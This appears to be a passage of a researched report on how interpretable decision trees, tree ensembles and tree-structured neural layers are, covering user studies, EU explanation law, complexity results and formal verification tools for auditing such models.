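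With the tree in view, participants predicted the network's answer correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. From memory, they scored 63.9% on both. The tree agreed with the network on only 90% of the examples, so that was the score for following it perfectly. Hiding the weights made no significant difference to participants' scores. Comments from 24 students who thought aloud in an earlier study suggest a reason. Students who saw weights could often manage by remembering which features counted for or against an answer. Those following a tree from memory had to recall the right feature and threshold at each step, and one compared a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72.

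Participants also had to change one feature so that the network's answer would change. For wine, those with the tree succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for those with the weights. For mushrooms there was no significant difference. The researchers conclude that counterfactual tasks are harder than forward ones. This is plausible, but the percentages exaggerate the difficulty when the tree itself is the classifier. In this study, someone could read the tree correctly, cross the right threshold and still fail because the network's boundary was somewhere else. Scores on the two tasks are also hard to compare, because guessing scores 50% on a yes/no prediction and there is no such baseline for choosing a feature and a new value.

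The animal survey is better evidence on this point, because the tree was the model itself. Scores fell from 97.6% for classifying an animal to 87.7% for working out how to change its class. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, the changed input was no harder for tree users than the original, but they were told the change and only had to predict its effect. Finding a change seems to be harder than predicting what it does.

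The students who thought aloud often took shortcuts. Some always changed the feature at the first unit, some changed the one just above the leaf, and some repeated a change they had made earlier. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used a computer model of people's reasoning to estimate that people with the tree repeated an earlier change, the least successful shortcut, in about 43% of trials.

All these scores come from people who had passed a test on the interface and the explanations. Another 300 people, almost half of those who took the test, failed it, and the researchers excluded them from the main experiment. A lender can't exclude applicants because they don't understand its explanations.

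### The same decisions in different forms

Two models can make identical decisions and still differ in how easy they are to use. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, asked 186 people, nearly all without military experience, to classify vehicles approaching a checkpoint as hostile or not. The decision depended on three yes/no features: whether the vehicle had several occupants, whether it slowed down, and whether there were other signs of a threat. Participants learned one of three models:

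- A sparse tree with three units, which can give an answer after any of them.
- A complete tree with seven units, which always tests all three features.
- A table that lists a risk for each of the eight combinations of features, with a rule to treat anything above 50% as hostile.

Participants studied the model for three minutes, then classified vehicles in video clips until they got each combination right five times in a row, which took at least 40 trials. About 15 minutes after learning the model, they had to reproduce it in a surprise memory test.

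| Model | Median trials to learn | Errors | Average memory score | Perfect memory scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse tree | 47 | 10.1% | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Complete tree | 52.5 | 12.6% | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| Table | 50.5 | 13.1% | 82.3% | 48.4% |

The extra tests in the complete tree are redundant, since the sparse tree gives the same answers without them. The experiment suggests that redundant tests make a tree harder to remember and apply. But the differences in errors are small, and the complete tree is also larger, so redundancy may not be the only cause.

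Tables did much better in an earlier experiment. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, which use weighted sums. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model and decided whether two models were equivalent. Tables gave significantly better accuracy, speed and confidence than the other formats, and the students preferred them.

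The two results may not conflict, because the best format probably depends on whether people will have the explanation in front of them. It is easy to look up a case in a table they can see, but hard to remember eight separate entries while a vehicle approaches.

People also seem to understand drawn trees better than text. People in the animal survey rated a drawn tree as much easier to understand than the same tree in plain text, and *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* reports that people predicted an automated agent's decisions more accurately from trees than from written explanations. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) taught people to recognise suspected cancer with different trees, then trained a program to predict how well people would understand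 a given tree. Choosing a tree with this program improved people's understanding and accuracy on a second task, about Crohn's disease.

### How small the tested trees are

None of these experiments shows that people can understand a structure of thousands of units. The largest tree in the animal survey had 11 leaves, and the trees for wine, mushrooms and checkpoints had at most eight. Slack and colleagues used some deeper trees, but participants only had to follow single routes through them. By comparison, Good and colleagues' tree for handwritten digits had about 320 units, and their random forest had about 38,000.

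Piltaver and colleagues warn against generalising their results to large trees. They say this limit isn't a drawback, because people rarely use large trees in practice. That may be true of people who classify cases by hand, but someone who has to approve a large model can't choose a smaller one to read.

High scores on small trees might not carry over to large ones, because larger trees give readers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a careful reader misreads 1% of tests, independently of one another. They would follow a route of 8 tests correctly 92% of the time, but a route of 40 tests only 67% of the time. If they also misread 1% of leaves and had to check all 321 leaves of the digit tree to judge a statement about it, they would finish without a mistake only 4% of the time. Real mistakes may be rarer or easier to catch, but no experiment described here measures them at this scale.

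### What the law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation that they can understand. The leading case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract for €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it too poor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, but an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient.

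In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must show her which of her data the company used. It must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

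Trade secrets don't remove the right either. A company that wants to protect one has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see (*Automated credit assessment*, the Court's 2025 press release).

The judgment's reasoning is easy to apply to a printed route, although it doesn't mention decision trees. A route of 40 tests describes every step in detail and would almost certainly fail. "Income below 40,000, no guarantor" also describes every step, but it is short and clear, so it might pass. Adding what would have changed the outcome, as contrastive reasons do, would be safer.

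Reducing a route can create a problem of its own. Suppose that a longer route also tests the applicant's age, but the refusal would have been the same at any age. A reduced reason correctly leaves age out, so the applicant wouldn't learn that the lender had used it. The lender should therefore list the data it used separately from the reason. For the applicant on 32,000 without a guarantor, a suitable letter might read:

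> We used your income and whether you have a guarantor. We refused the loan because you earn less than 40,000 and have no guarantor. We would have granted it if you had earned at least 40,000 or had a guarantor.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for assessing people's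 creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the loan tree would be covered.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether that date still holds. In July 2026 the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that this law postpones the obligations of providers and users of stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out that the Act's general application date hasn't changed, and that the new law postpones only certain obligations and categories of system. Article 86 gives a right to the affected person, which suggests that it already applies, but it also imposes a duty on users of high-risk systems, so it may have been postponed with their other duties. A cautious lender would assume that it already applies.

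A printed route can supply at most part of what Article 86 requires. If a loan officer reviews the tree's output, the letter also has to explain what the tree contributed and what the officer decided. If the officer refused the loan because of something the tree never tested, the route could be accurate and still omit the main reason. Before using such a letter, the lender could show it to people outside the company and ask them what would have changed the decision.

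## Why simple units do not guarantee a transparent whole

The letter to the refused applicant is short because the loan tree has only two units. A much larger structure can be harder to inspect, even if each unit is still simple. People who build such structures often say they are just as open to inspection, but this assumes that whatever is true of every unit is also true of the whole. That assumption holds for speed, since a route through ten quick units is also quick, but not for accuracy or for how easily anyone can answer questions about the model.

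### How errors add up along a route

Suppose an input passes through twelve units, and each routes it correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve are right is 0.99¹² = 0.886, so about one input in nine is misrouted at least once. For 99% of inputs to get through without an error, each unit would have to be right 99.92% of the time. If the units' errors are not independent, the chance that all twelve are right can still only range from 88%, when no two units fail on the same input, to 99%, when they all fail on the same inputs.

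*Inconsistent Node Flattening for Improving Top-down Hierarchical Classification* (Naik and Rangwala, 2017) explains that units lower down can't correct a mistake made higher up. In the loan tree this does limited harm, because two leaves hold "grant", and an applicant with a guarantor gets the loan even if unit 1 gets the income wrong. In a hierarchy of categories, each class usually has one leaf, so any mistake along the path produces a wrong answer. Naik and Rangwala trace many of the early mistakes to hierarchies that experts drew up somewhat arbitrarily, and remove the groupings that don't fit the data.

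In *HCRE*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured where their hierarchical classifier makes mistakes. It works out how two people, places or things mentioned in different documents are related, choosing from 277 relations. A language model makes four decisions in turn: whether there is any relation, which field it belongs to (such as politics or finance), what types of thing it connects, and which relation it is. In their error analysis, the final answer was wrong in 71.9% of cases. The first decision, a choice between two options, accounted for 65.4 percentage points of that, and the other three together added 6.6.

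They then had the model check each choice by asking it again with the leading options replaced by their subcategories. The first decision was now wrong in 27.3% of cases, and the share of correct final answers rose from 28.1% to 55.2%. The check works because it brings information from lower levels into the decision above, which an ordinary tree can't do. These units are calls to a large language model and are wrong far more than 1% of the time, so the figures don't carry over to simple units, but they show how much the final answer can depend on the top unit.

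A reviewer can look for the same pattern by recording the depth of the first incorrect decision behind each wrong answer. *H²EDL* (2026) uses this measure on images of skin lesions, because accuracy alone gives the same weight to confusing two kinds of mole as to classifying a melanoma as harmless.

A classifier can make worse decisions than necessary even when each of its units makes the best possible decision. Suppose that, given a patient's symptoms, the chance of flu is 30%, of a cold 30% and of an allergy 40%. Unit 1 separates infections from allergies, and it correctly chooses infection, which has a 60% chance. Unit 2 must then choose between flu and a cold, and either answer is correct only 30% of the time. Answering "allergy" would be correct 40% of the time. Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar (2009), in *Error-Correcting Tournaments*, prove that every binary tree over three or more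 classes has this weakness for some distribution of the classes.

Their remedy, the filter tree, trains the lowest units first. If unit 2 picks flu for this patient, unit 1 learns to choose between flu and allergy, and correctly picks allergy. The tree's excess error (its error beyond that of the best possible classifier) is then at most the average excess error of its units multiplied by its depth. For twelve levels and an average of 1%, the limit is 12%. But unit 1 now compares allergy with whichever infection unit 2 picks, so the natural label "infection or allergy" is inaccurate, and nobody can describe unit 1 correctly without knowing what unit 2 does.

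### Interpretability as the cost of answering questions

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, propose comparing kinds of model by how much work a computer needs to answer questions about them. One kind is more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question belongs to an easier class of problems. They consider models with yes/no features and four questions:

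- What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to alter this prediction?
- Is this set of features a sufficient reason for the prediction?
- What is the smallest sufficient reason?
- If some features are fixed and the rest can vary, how many of the possible inputs get a "yes"?

For a tree of single-feature units, a program can find the smallest change in one pass from the leaves upwards. At each unit, it counts zero changes for keeping the input on its present branch and one for moving it to the other. It adds the number of changes already worked out for the part of the tree below each branch, keeps the lower total, and moves up. It can count the inputs that get a "yes" in a similar pass. Finding the smallest sufficient reason, however, is hard even for one tree.

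In a linear unit, sorting the weights answers most of the questions. Suppose four facts are worth 5, 3, 2 and 1 points, the unit outputs yes at 6 points or more, and an applicant has all four. Removing the largest fact leaves 6 points, which is still a yes. Removing the two largest leaves 3, so the smallest change that reverses the answer is removing two facts. The two largest facts are also the smallest sufficient reason for the yes, because they total 8 points and no single fact is worth more than 5.

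The hard question for a linear unit is how many combinations of facts reach the threshold, because there is no general shortcut for counting them. Sixty facts have more than a billion billion combinations. But if the weights are small whole numbers, a program can keep a running tally of how many combinations give each total, and for any weights it can quickly approximate the count as closely as the user wants.

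Neither trees nor linear units are more interpretable on every question, because counting is easier for trees and finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear units. All four questions are hard for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues also find evidence that depth makes networks harder to explain. Under standard assumptions, finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks of 6 layers than for networks of 36, if their weights don't have too many digits.

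### What voting does to simple models

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, ask the same questions about voting ensembles. They add a fifth question, about calculating Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features.

In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No known method is fast in every case for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem instantly. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem.

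| Question | One tree | One linear model | Vote of trees or of linear models | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the inputs that get a "yes" | Fast | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
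| Shapley values | Fast | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

By this standard, a vote of decision trees is as hard to explain as a neural network. Individual trees are mostly easy to explain, so the difficulty comes from combining them. Voting does not make neural networks harder to explain, because a program can merge several networks and their vote into one larger network.

Making the members smaller doesn't help. Suppose we have a long list of rules with three conditions each, such as "employed, no debts, under 30". We turn each rule into a tree of three units that votes yes if all three conditions hold. If there are m of these trees, we add m − 1 trees that always vote yes. One more yes then makes a majority, so the ensemble outputs yes whenever at least one rule applies. A person can read any of the trees in seconds. But to find out whether the ensemble ever outputs no, they have to determine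 whether the rules cover every possible case, which is a coNP-complete problem. Bassan and colleagues base their proof on this problem.

Reducing the number of trees does help. Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, so a program can go through the combinations of leaves, discard those that no input could reach together, and work out the vote for each of the others. Three trees of 333 leaves each have about 37 million combinations. A hundred trees of 10 leaves each have about the same number of leaves in total, but 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. For any fixed number of trees, four of the five questions can be answered fast in the table's sense, although the exponent in the running time grows with the number of trees. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard because it is hard even for a single tree.

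Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who want explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This also makes it easier for a person to trace one prediction. If the trees are balanced, a prediction takes about 25 tests with three trees of 333 leaves each, but more than 300 with a hundred trees of 10 leaves each.

When just two linear models vote, it is already hard to check a sufficient reason for their prediction or to find the smallest change to the input that would alter it.

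### Two readable units that are hard to analyse together

These results don't apply directly to a tree with hard routing, because every input ends at one leaf and there is no vote. If each unit tests a single feature, it is easy to tell whether any input can reach a given leaf. The route is impossible only if its tests contradict each other about some feature, as "income at least 40,000" and "income below 30,000" do. With linear units, telling whether a leaf can be reached becomes hard again after two steps.

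Suppose a lender gives points for five yes/no facts about an applicant, worth 15, 22, 33, 41 and 58, and uses this tree:

- Unit 1 tests whether the total is at least 100. No leads to "grant", yes to unit 2.
- Unit 2 tests whether the total is at most 100. Yes leads to "refuse", no to "grant".

The tree refuses only applicants with exactly 100 points. None of the 32 combinations of facts adds up to 100, so it never refuses anyone. If both thresholds were 99, it would refuse only applicants who have the last two facts and no others, since 41 + 58 = 99. Nothing about either unit reveals this difference, and the only obvious way to find it is to try the combinations.

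The same construction works for any list of positive whole-number weights w₁, …, wₙ and any threshold t:

1. Let xᵢ be 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false. Unit 1 tests whether w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t, and unit 2 tests whether the same sum is ≤ t.
2. An input gets two yeses exactly when the sum equals t.
3. The facts that are true pick out a subset of the weights, and the sum is the total of that subset. So some input reaches the leaf exactly when some subset of the weights adds up to t.
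4. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Since writing down the tree takes almost no work, a fast method for deciding whether a leaf is reachable would also solve subset-sum.
5. If someone produces an input that reaches the leaf, anyone can check it by adding up the weights. The reachability question is therefore no harder than NP, which makes it NP-complete too.

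This tree has two units and three leaves, like the loan tree, and a clerk could work out any applicant's result in under a minute. But proving that it never refuses anyone is coNP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use the same technique in their proof for two voting models. One model votes yes below the target, and the other votes yes above it. A tie counts as yes, so the answer is no only at the target itself.

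This difficulty depends on large weights. If sixty facts are worth at most 100 points each, there are at most 6,001 possible totals, and a program can find which ones occur by adding one fact at a time. But a long route can also make the problem hard, even when the weights are small. Suppose each unit tests whether at least one of three conditions holds, which takes only weights of 1 and −1. Deciding whether any input gets a yes from every unit is then 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem.

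Reachability is easy to check again when the features are continuous. Each test on a route is then a linear inequality, and finding an input that satisfies all of them is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of features. Checking a whole tree takes one linear program per leaf. In the example with a threshold of 100, if every fact could take any value from 0 to 1, setting each to 100/169 would give exactly 100 points, so the "refuse" leaf would be reachable.

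That answer is useless if the facts are yes/no, because an applicant either has a guarantor or doesn't, and 59% is not a possible value. A linear program that allows fractions can still prove that a leaf is unreachable, because if no fractional input reaches it, no real applicant does either. But any input the program finds may be impossible. The kind of data can therefore matter more to an auditor than the number of units.

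### Short routes through thousands of units

In some neural networks, an input takes a short route through a very large tree. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain feedforward layers in which every neuron normally processes every input. *Fast Feedforward Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2023) replaces such a layer with a tree. Each branching point is a single neuron that acts as a linear unit, and each leaf is a small network. Training uses soft routing, with an optional penalty on undecided units. After training, each unit sends the input down only one branch.

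A layer with d levels of units and ℓ neurons in each leaf has 2ᵈ − 1 + 2ᵈℓ neurons, and each input uses d + ℓ of them. With seven levels and one neuron per leaf, each input uses eight of the 255 neurons. An image classifier with layers of this kind had an accuracy of 79.8%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary layers.

In *Exponentially Faster Language Modeling* (2023), the same two researchers took the idea much further. Each feedforward layer of their language model has 4,095 neurons, and each input uses 12 of them, or 0.3%. Every neuron on the route both determines the next branch and adds to the layer's output. The model averaged 83.0 on seven language tasks, the same as BERT-base, a standard model of similar size. On an eighth task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, it scored 35.1, compared with 51.3 for BERT-base.

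Belcak and Wattenhofer suggest that the regions into which such a tree divides its inputs could help with interpretability. A short list of linear inequalities describes each region exactly. But their experiments measure accuracy and speed, not whether the regions mean anything to people.

A classifier built from simple units may still be hard to understand. A route of 12 units is much shorter than the 40-test route for thyroid disease, but in a layer of BERT's size each unit assigns weights to 768 numbers, so the route involves 9,216 weights. These numbers are outputs of earlier layers, and most have no name. Each word or part of a word also takes its own route in every layer, so a sentence has no single route that could explain the model's answer.

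Checking whether a neuron can be reached doesn't help either. A linear program can determine whether some list of 768 numbers would reach a given neuron, but not whether any text would produce those numbers, because that depends on all the earlier layers.

Even the most heavily used routes may have little meaning. In *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale*, Sedghi, Schiewer and colleagues (2026) trained 1.3-billion-parameter language models whose feedforward layers consist of several trees side by side. With six levels of routing, about 6% of the neurons in those layers were active at a time, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 17.57. Perplexity was 16.61 with four levels and 15.83 for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of data.

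Sedghi and colleagues found that the leftmost route received more than half of the inputs. In trees with seven levels, 20% of the leaves received no inputs. They traced the imbalance to the function that each neuron applies to its score. This function almost cancels the training signal when the score is negative, and the scores gradually drift towards the left-hand branch. Applying the function after adding up the neurons' outputs spread inputs much more evenly across the routes but slightly reduced performance.

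The training method, not the text, explains much of why half of all inputs took the same route, so someone who looked only for what those inputs had in common could miss the reason. Sedghi and colleagues say only that the tree structure may make these models easier to understand.

### How much the hardness results matter

Nobody would deliberately build the tree that refuses only applicants with exactly 100 points. A proof that some models are hard to analyse is therefore weak evidence about the models that lenders and hospitals use. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse the worst case, and suggest identifying the characteristics that make particular models easier or harder to interpret in practice. The experiments with single trees support this caution, since programs found the smallest sufficient reasons within minutes even though the problem is NP-hard.

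The argument that simple units make the whole transparent is meant to cover any structure built from such units, so a single worst-case counterexample, such as the two-unit tree, refutes it. Worst cases also affect what a reviewer can demand. For the kinds of model marked "fast" in the table, a supplier can reasonably promise an answer for any model of that kind. For other kinds, the only way to find out whether a particular model can be checked is to try a solver on it. If the solver runs out of time, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the property holds.

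The classes in the table hardly matter for small models, because they describe how quickly the work grows as models get larger. A vote among three trees with two leaves each is a "hard" kind of model, but it has only eight combinations of leaves, which a person could check on paper.

A more basic objection is that a computer can answer a question easily and still give an answer people can't understand. A program can find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear unit's decision almost instantly, even with 400 features, but that reason might contain 200 of them. Izza and colleagues found that even a single tree can have reasons too long for people to use. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have the right definition of interpretability, and they note that most definitions refer directly to people.

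The objection shows only that fast answers aren't enough for understanding. They still matter, because someone who reads a large structure unit by unit is unlikely to answer a question that a computer with the same information can't. A reviewer who claims to have answered such a question by inspection should therefore be able to produce a proof.

The two standards can also favour different designs. One linear unit can replace a long series of single-feature tests, so a person has fewer steps to follow. But if the features are yes/no facts, this replacement may make it much harder to find out which leaves any applicant could reach.

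## Auditing a structure of thousands of units

A full tree with twelve levels of two-way units has 4,095 units. At one minute per unit, reading it once takes 68 hours, or nearly two working weeks. After that, the reader still knows little about how the units work together. The tree has 4,096 routes, and checking whether any two treat similar applicants inconsistently means comparing more than eight million pairs.

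Real trees can be larger. Izza and colleagues list one with 9,969 units and leaves in total, grown from data on fatal road accidents. If every unit has two branches, 4,984 of these are units, which would take 83 hours to read. The tree has 60 levels, though a balanced tree of that size would need only 13. The routes of 42 and 48 tests discussed earlier come from this tree, and a third route has 29. Despite its size, the tree classifies only 76% of cases correctly.

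People make mistakes on much smaller trees than this, so a reviewer has to combine reading with programs. A workable order is:

1. State the property to check.
2. List the units and leaves, with the support of each.
3. Read the branches that carry most cases.
4. Query the whole structure with a program.
5. Examine the rare branches separately.
6. Record what the audit did not cover.

### Stating the property and listing the leaves

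A program can check a property only if the property specifies which inputs it covers, what the model must do with them, and what values the other features may take. For example, a program can check whether the model ever refuses someone who has a guarantor and has never missed a payment, but not whether it "treats applicants fairly".

Earthquake engineering has some clear examples. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, audits models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, usually towards a river bank or another open face. The models use groundwater depth, slope, distance to the nearest open face and the strength of the shaking, measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity. Kumar sets four rules:

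- If the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the model must not predict sliding.
- Stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- More than 2.5 kilometres from an open face, with shaking below 0.35 g, the model must not predict sliding.
- The third rule must hold at least where the ground is almost flat.

Any model that obeys the third rule also obeys the fourth, which is included to show how serious a violation of the third is. Proving that a model obeys a rule doesn't show that the rule is right. Kumar chose the thresholds to suit the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, and engineers elsewhere would need different ones.

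The reviewer measures each leaf's support by running recent cases through the tree and counting how many reach that leaf. The training examples are a poor substitute if the applicants have changed since training. Suppose 10,000 recent applications go through the twelve-level tree, and 50 leaves receive 80% of them while 2,000 leaves receive none. The routes to those 50 leaves contain at most 600 tests, which would take ten hours to read at one minute each. The actual reading time is shorter because the routes share their first tests.

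On these routes, the reader judges what a program can't: whether each feature means what its name suggests, whether a threshold has a plausible reason, and whether the lender may lawfully use the feature. This still leaves 2,000 applicants on routes that nobody has read.

### Querying a single tree

For a tree with hard routing and single-feature units, all the main queries use the results of one calculation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, describe it as giving every leaf a box, meaning a permitted range for each feature. The program starts at the first unit with no limits on any feature, and each branch narrows one range. After the test "income at least 40,000", the "yes" branch has a lower limit of 40,000 on income, and the "no" branch has an upper limit just below 40,000. The box at each leaf contains exactly the inputs that end there.

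No input can reach a leaf if any range in its box is empty. Otherwise, some combination of values reaches it, though perhaps no real person has that combination. To check a promise never to refuse anyone with a guarantor, the program searches for a reachable "refuse" leaf whose box allows a guarantor. If it finds one, any input in that box with a guarantor is a counterexample. If it finds none, the promise holds for every possible applicant.

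**Can raising a feature ever lower the score?** The program compares pairs of leaves with different scores. Raising income can lower the score if the two leaves overlap on every other feature and the lower-scoring leaf allows some income above the lowest one the other leaf allows. In the loan tree, the "refuse" leaf overlaps with the first "grant" leaf on the guarantor, but its incomes are all lower. It doesn't overlap with the second "grant" leaf, because one requires a guarantor and the other requires none. So raising an applicant's income never changes a grant to a refusal. A tree with 4,985 leaves has 12.4 million pairs, which is far too many for a person to check but not for a computer.

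**Does a protected attribute alter the result?** The law restricts discrimination based on protected attributes, such as sex or ethnicity. The program again compares pairs of leaves, this time for two with different predictions whose boxes overlap on every attribute except the protected one. Any such pair describes a possible person whose result would change if only that attribute were different.

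**How near is the closest input with another outcome?** Let a leaf's range for feature t run from lₜ to rₜ. To bring an input x into that range, the feature has to change by

εₜ = lₜ − xₜ if xₜ is too low, xₜ − rₜ if it is too high, and 0 if it is already inside.

The distance to the leaf is the largest of these changes, and the answer is the smallest distance to any leaf with a different prediction. Features need a common scale first, or a change of 1 in income will count as much as a year of age. In the loan tree, an applicant who earns 41,000 and has no guarantor is about 1,000 away from a refusal. That margin is too small if applicants tend to round their incomes to the nearest 5,000, because rounding alone could change the prediction.

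Chen and colleagues give a version of the distance query whose running time is proportional to the size of the tree. Other searches of single trees are also fast. When Izza and colleagues timed two ways of finding a minimal reason on 30 of ITI's trees, the slowest search took 0.16 seconds.

### Querying an ensemble

In a boosted ensemble, each tree adds a number to a score, and training fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. As with a vote of trees, the program has to consider combinations of leaves. Chen and colleagues show that if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a common region. The program can therefore link each pair of leaves whose boxes overlap, then search for a set of leaves, one from each tree, that are all linked to each other and whose numbers add up to a different outcome.

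With K trees, n leaves per tree and d features, the worst-case time grows in proportion to the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. For 100 trees with 24 leaves each and only four features, nᴷ is about 10¹³⁸ and (2Kn)ᵈ is about 5 × 10¹⁴. Having few features can therefore greatly limit the worst-case time even when there are many trees.

Kumar's main model is almost exactly this size, with 100 trees, four features and 2,380 leaves. Kumar translates each tree into nested if-then-else statements and passes them to a solver, a general-purpose program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions. The conditions include the opposite of the rule, so any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the rule holds.

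In a simplified version with two trees, the model predicts sliding if the trees' outputs add up to more than 0, and the rule forbids this prediction where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. At such depths, tree 1 gives −0.1 for shaking below 0.42 g and 0.05 for stronger shaking. Tree 2 gives 0.2 within a kilometre of an open face and −0.3 further away. The solver can choose 0.05 and 0.2, which add up to 0.25. An input with groundwater at 5.5 metres, shaking of 0.45 g and an open face 0.5 kilometres away produces this total, so the model breaks the rule.

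The full model, which was 82.5% accurate, broke all four rules, and the solver found each counterexample within a second. In one, increasing the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the predicted risk. Kumar then retrained the model, constraining the direction in which three features could move the score. Accuracy fell to 69.3%, and the retrained model followed only the rule about shaking.

Proving directly that stronger shaking never lowers the model's output took 480 seconds, because the solver had to compare two copies of the model. Checking the 100 trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds. The model's output is the sum of the trees' outputs, so if stronger shaking never lowers the output of any single tree, it can't lower the sum. This check can prove the rule but not refute it, because a fall in one tree's output may be outweighed by rises in others.

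Kumar trained 33 models, and none was both more than 80% accurate and fully compliant with the rules. The most compliant model satisfied three rules and was 67.2% accurate. It narrowly violated the groundwater rule, giving a 50.3% probability of sliding at a point with groundwater at 5.003 metres. The large loss of accuracy suggests that the unconstrained models were getting useful information from the patterns that broke the rules, perhaps because the strength of shaking in a single earthquake is also related to location. That wouldn't make these patterns safe to use for predicting slides in the next earthquake.

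A solver checks a translation of the model, and the translation may not match the original. The training program Kumar used rounds numbers to 32 bits and stores a starting score separately from the trees. Leaving out that score would shift every prediction. Kumar therefore ran every counterexample through the original model. A proof can't be tested this directly, so a reviewer who relies on one should first compare the translation with the model on many inputs.

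Explanations of single predictions can miss a violation that a solver finds. For one input with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the model predicted sliding with 91% confidence. SHAP, a popular program based on Shapley values, ranked groundwater last of the four features for that prediction. An engineer reading the ranking would see strong shaking, a steep slope and an open face nearby, and would have little reason to question the prediction.

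### How large a model the verifiers can handle

Several recent verifiers focus on protected attributes. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) searches for two inputs that differ only in chosen features but get different results. Such pairs often don't resemble anyone in the data, so *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) searches for pairs close to real examples.

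A single pair might be a rare exception, so *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common the problem is. The thresholds in an ensemble divide the possible inputs into regions, and every input in a region gets the same score. The paper's program, XCount, counts the regions from which a change in the chosen feature alone would move the score by more than a set amount. It is designed to come within 10% of the true count with 90% confidence. One region may contain thousands of applicants and another none, so a lender would still have to count the real applicants in the affected regions.

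| Verifier | Question | Size and result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2019) | How far can an input change before the prediction does? | 200 trees on images of digits: 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for an earlier method |
| Kumar (2026) | Does a stated rule hold? | 100 trees with four features: under a second to find a violation, up to 480 seconds for a proof |
| Varshney and colleagues (2026) | Can chosen features alter the result? | Up to 800 trees with eight levels |
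| Naik and colleagues (2026) | From how many regions can they alter it? | 10 to 100 trees with three to six levels: 1,552 of 3,194 problems solved within 30 minutes each |

The last row shows the limits of what a reviewer can promise. XCount, the program by Naik and colleagues, solved more than twice as many problems as the best general-purpose counting program, which solved 721, but it still failed on more than half. It finished less than 50% of the time on ensembles with over 400 distinct thresholds. The tests were also fairly easy, because they considered only changes that cross one threshold of the chosen feature.

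Varshney and colleagues handled much larger ensembles, but they only had to find one pair, which is easier than counting regions. The type of model matters as well as its size. Kumar's solver took 22 minutes to answer one query about a different type of model with the same four features.

If a query runs out of time, the reviewer can still get part of an answer. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) divides the range of inputs in two and checks each part separately, so a proof may succeed for incomes below 50,000 even if it fails for higher ones. The program in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) computes upper and lower limits on the score. If refusal requires a score of 0.5 and the upper limit for people with guarantors is 0.4, the reviewer can conclude that none of them will be refused, even without knowing the exact maximum.

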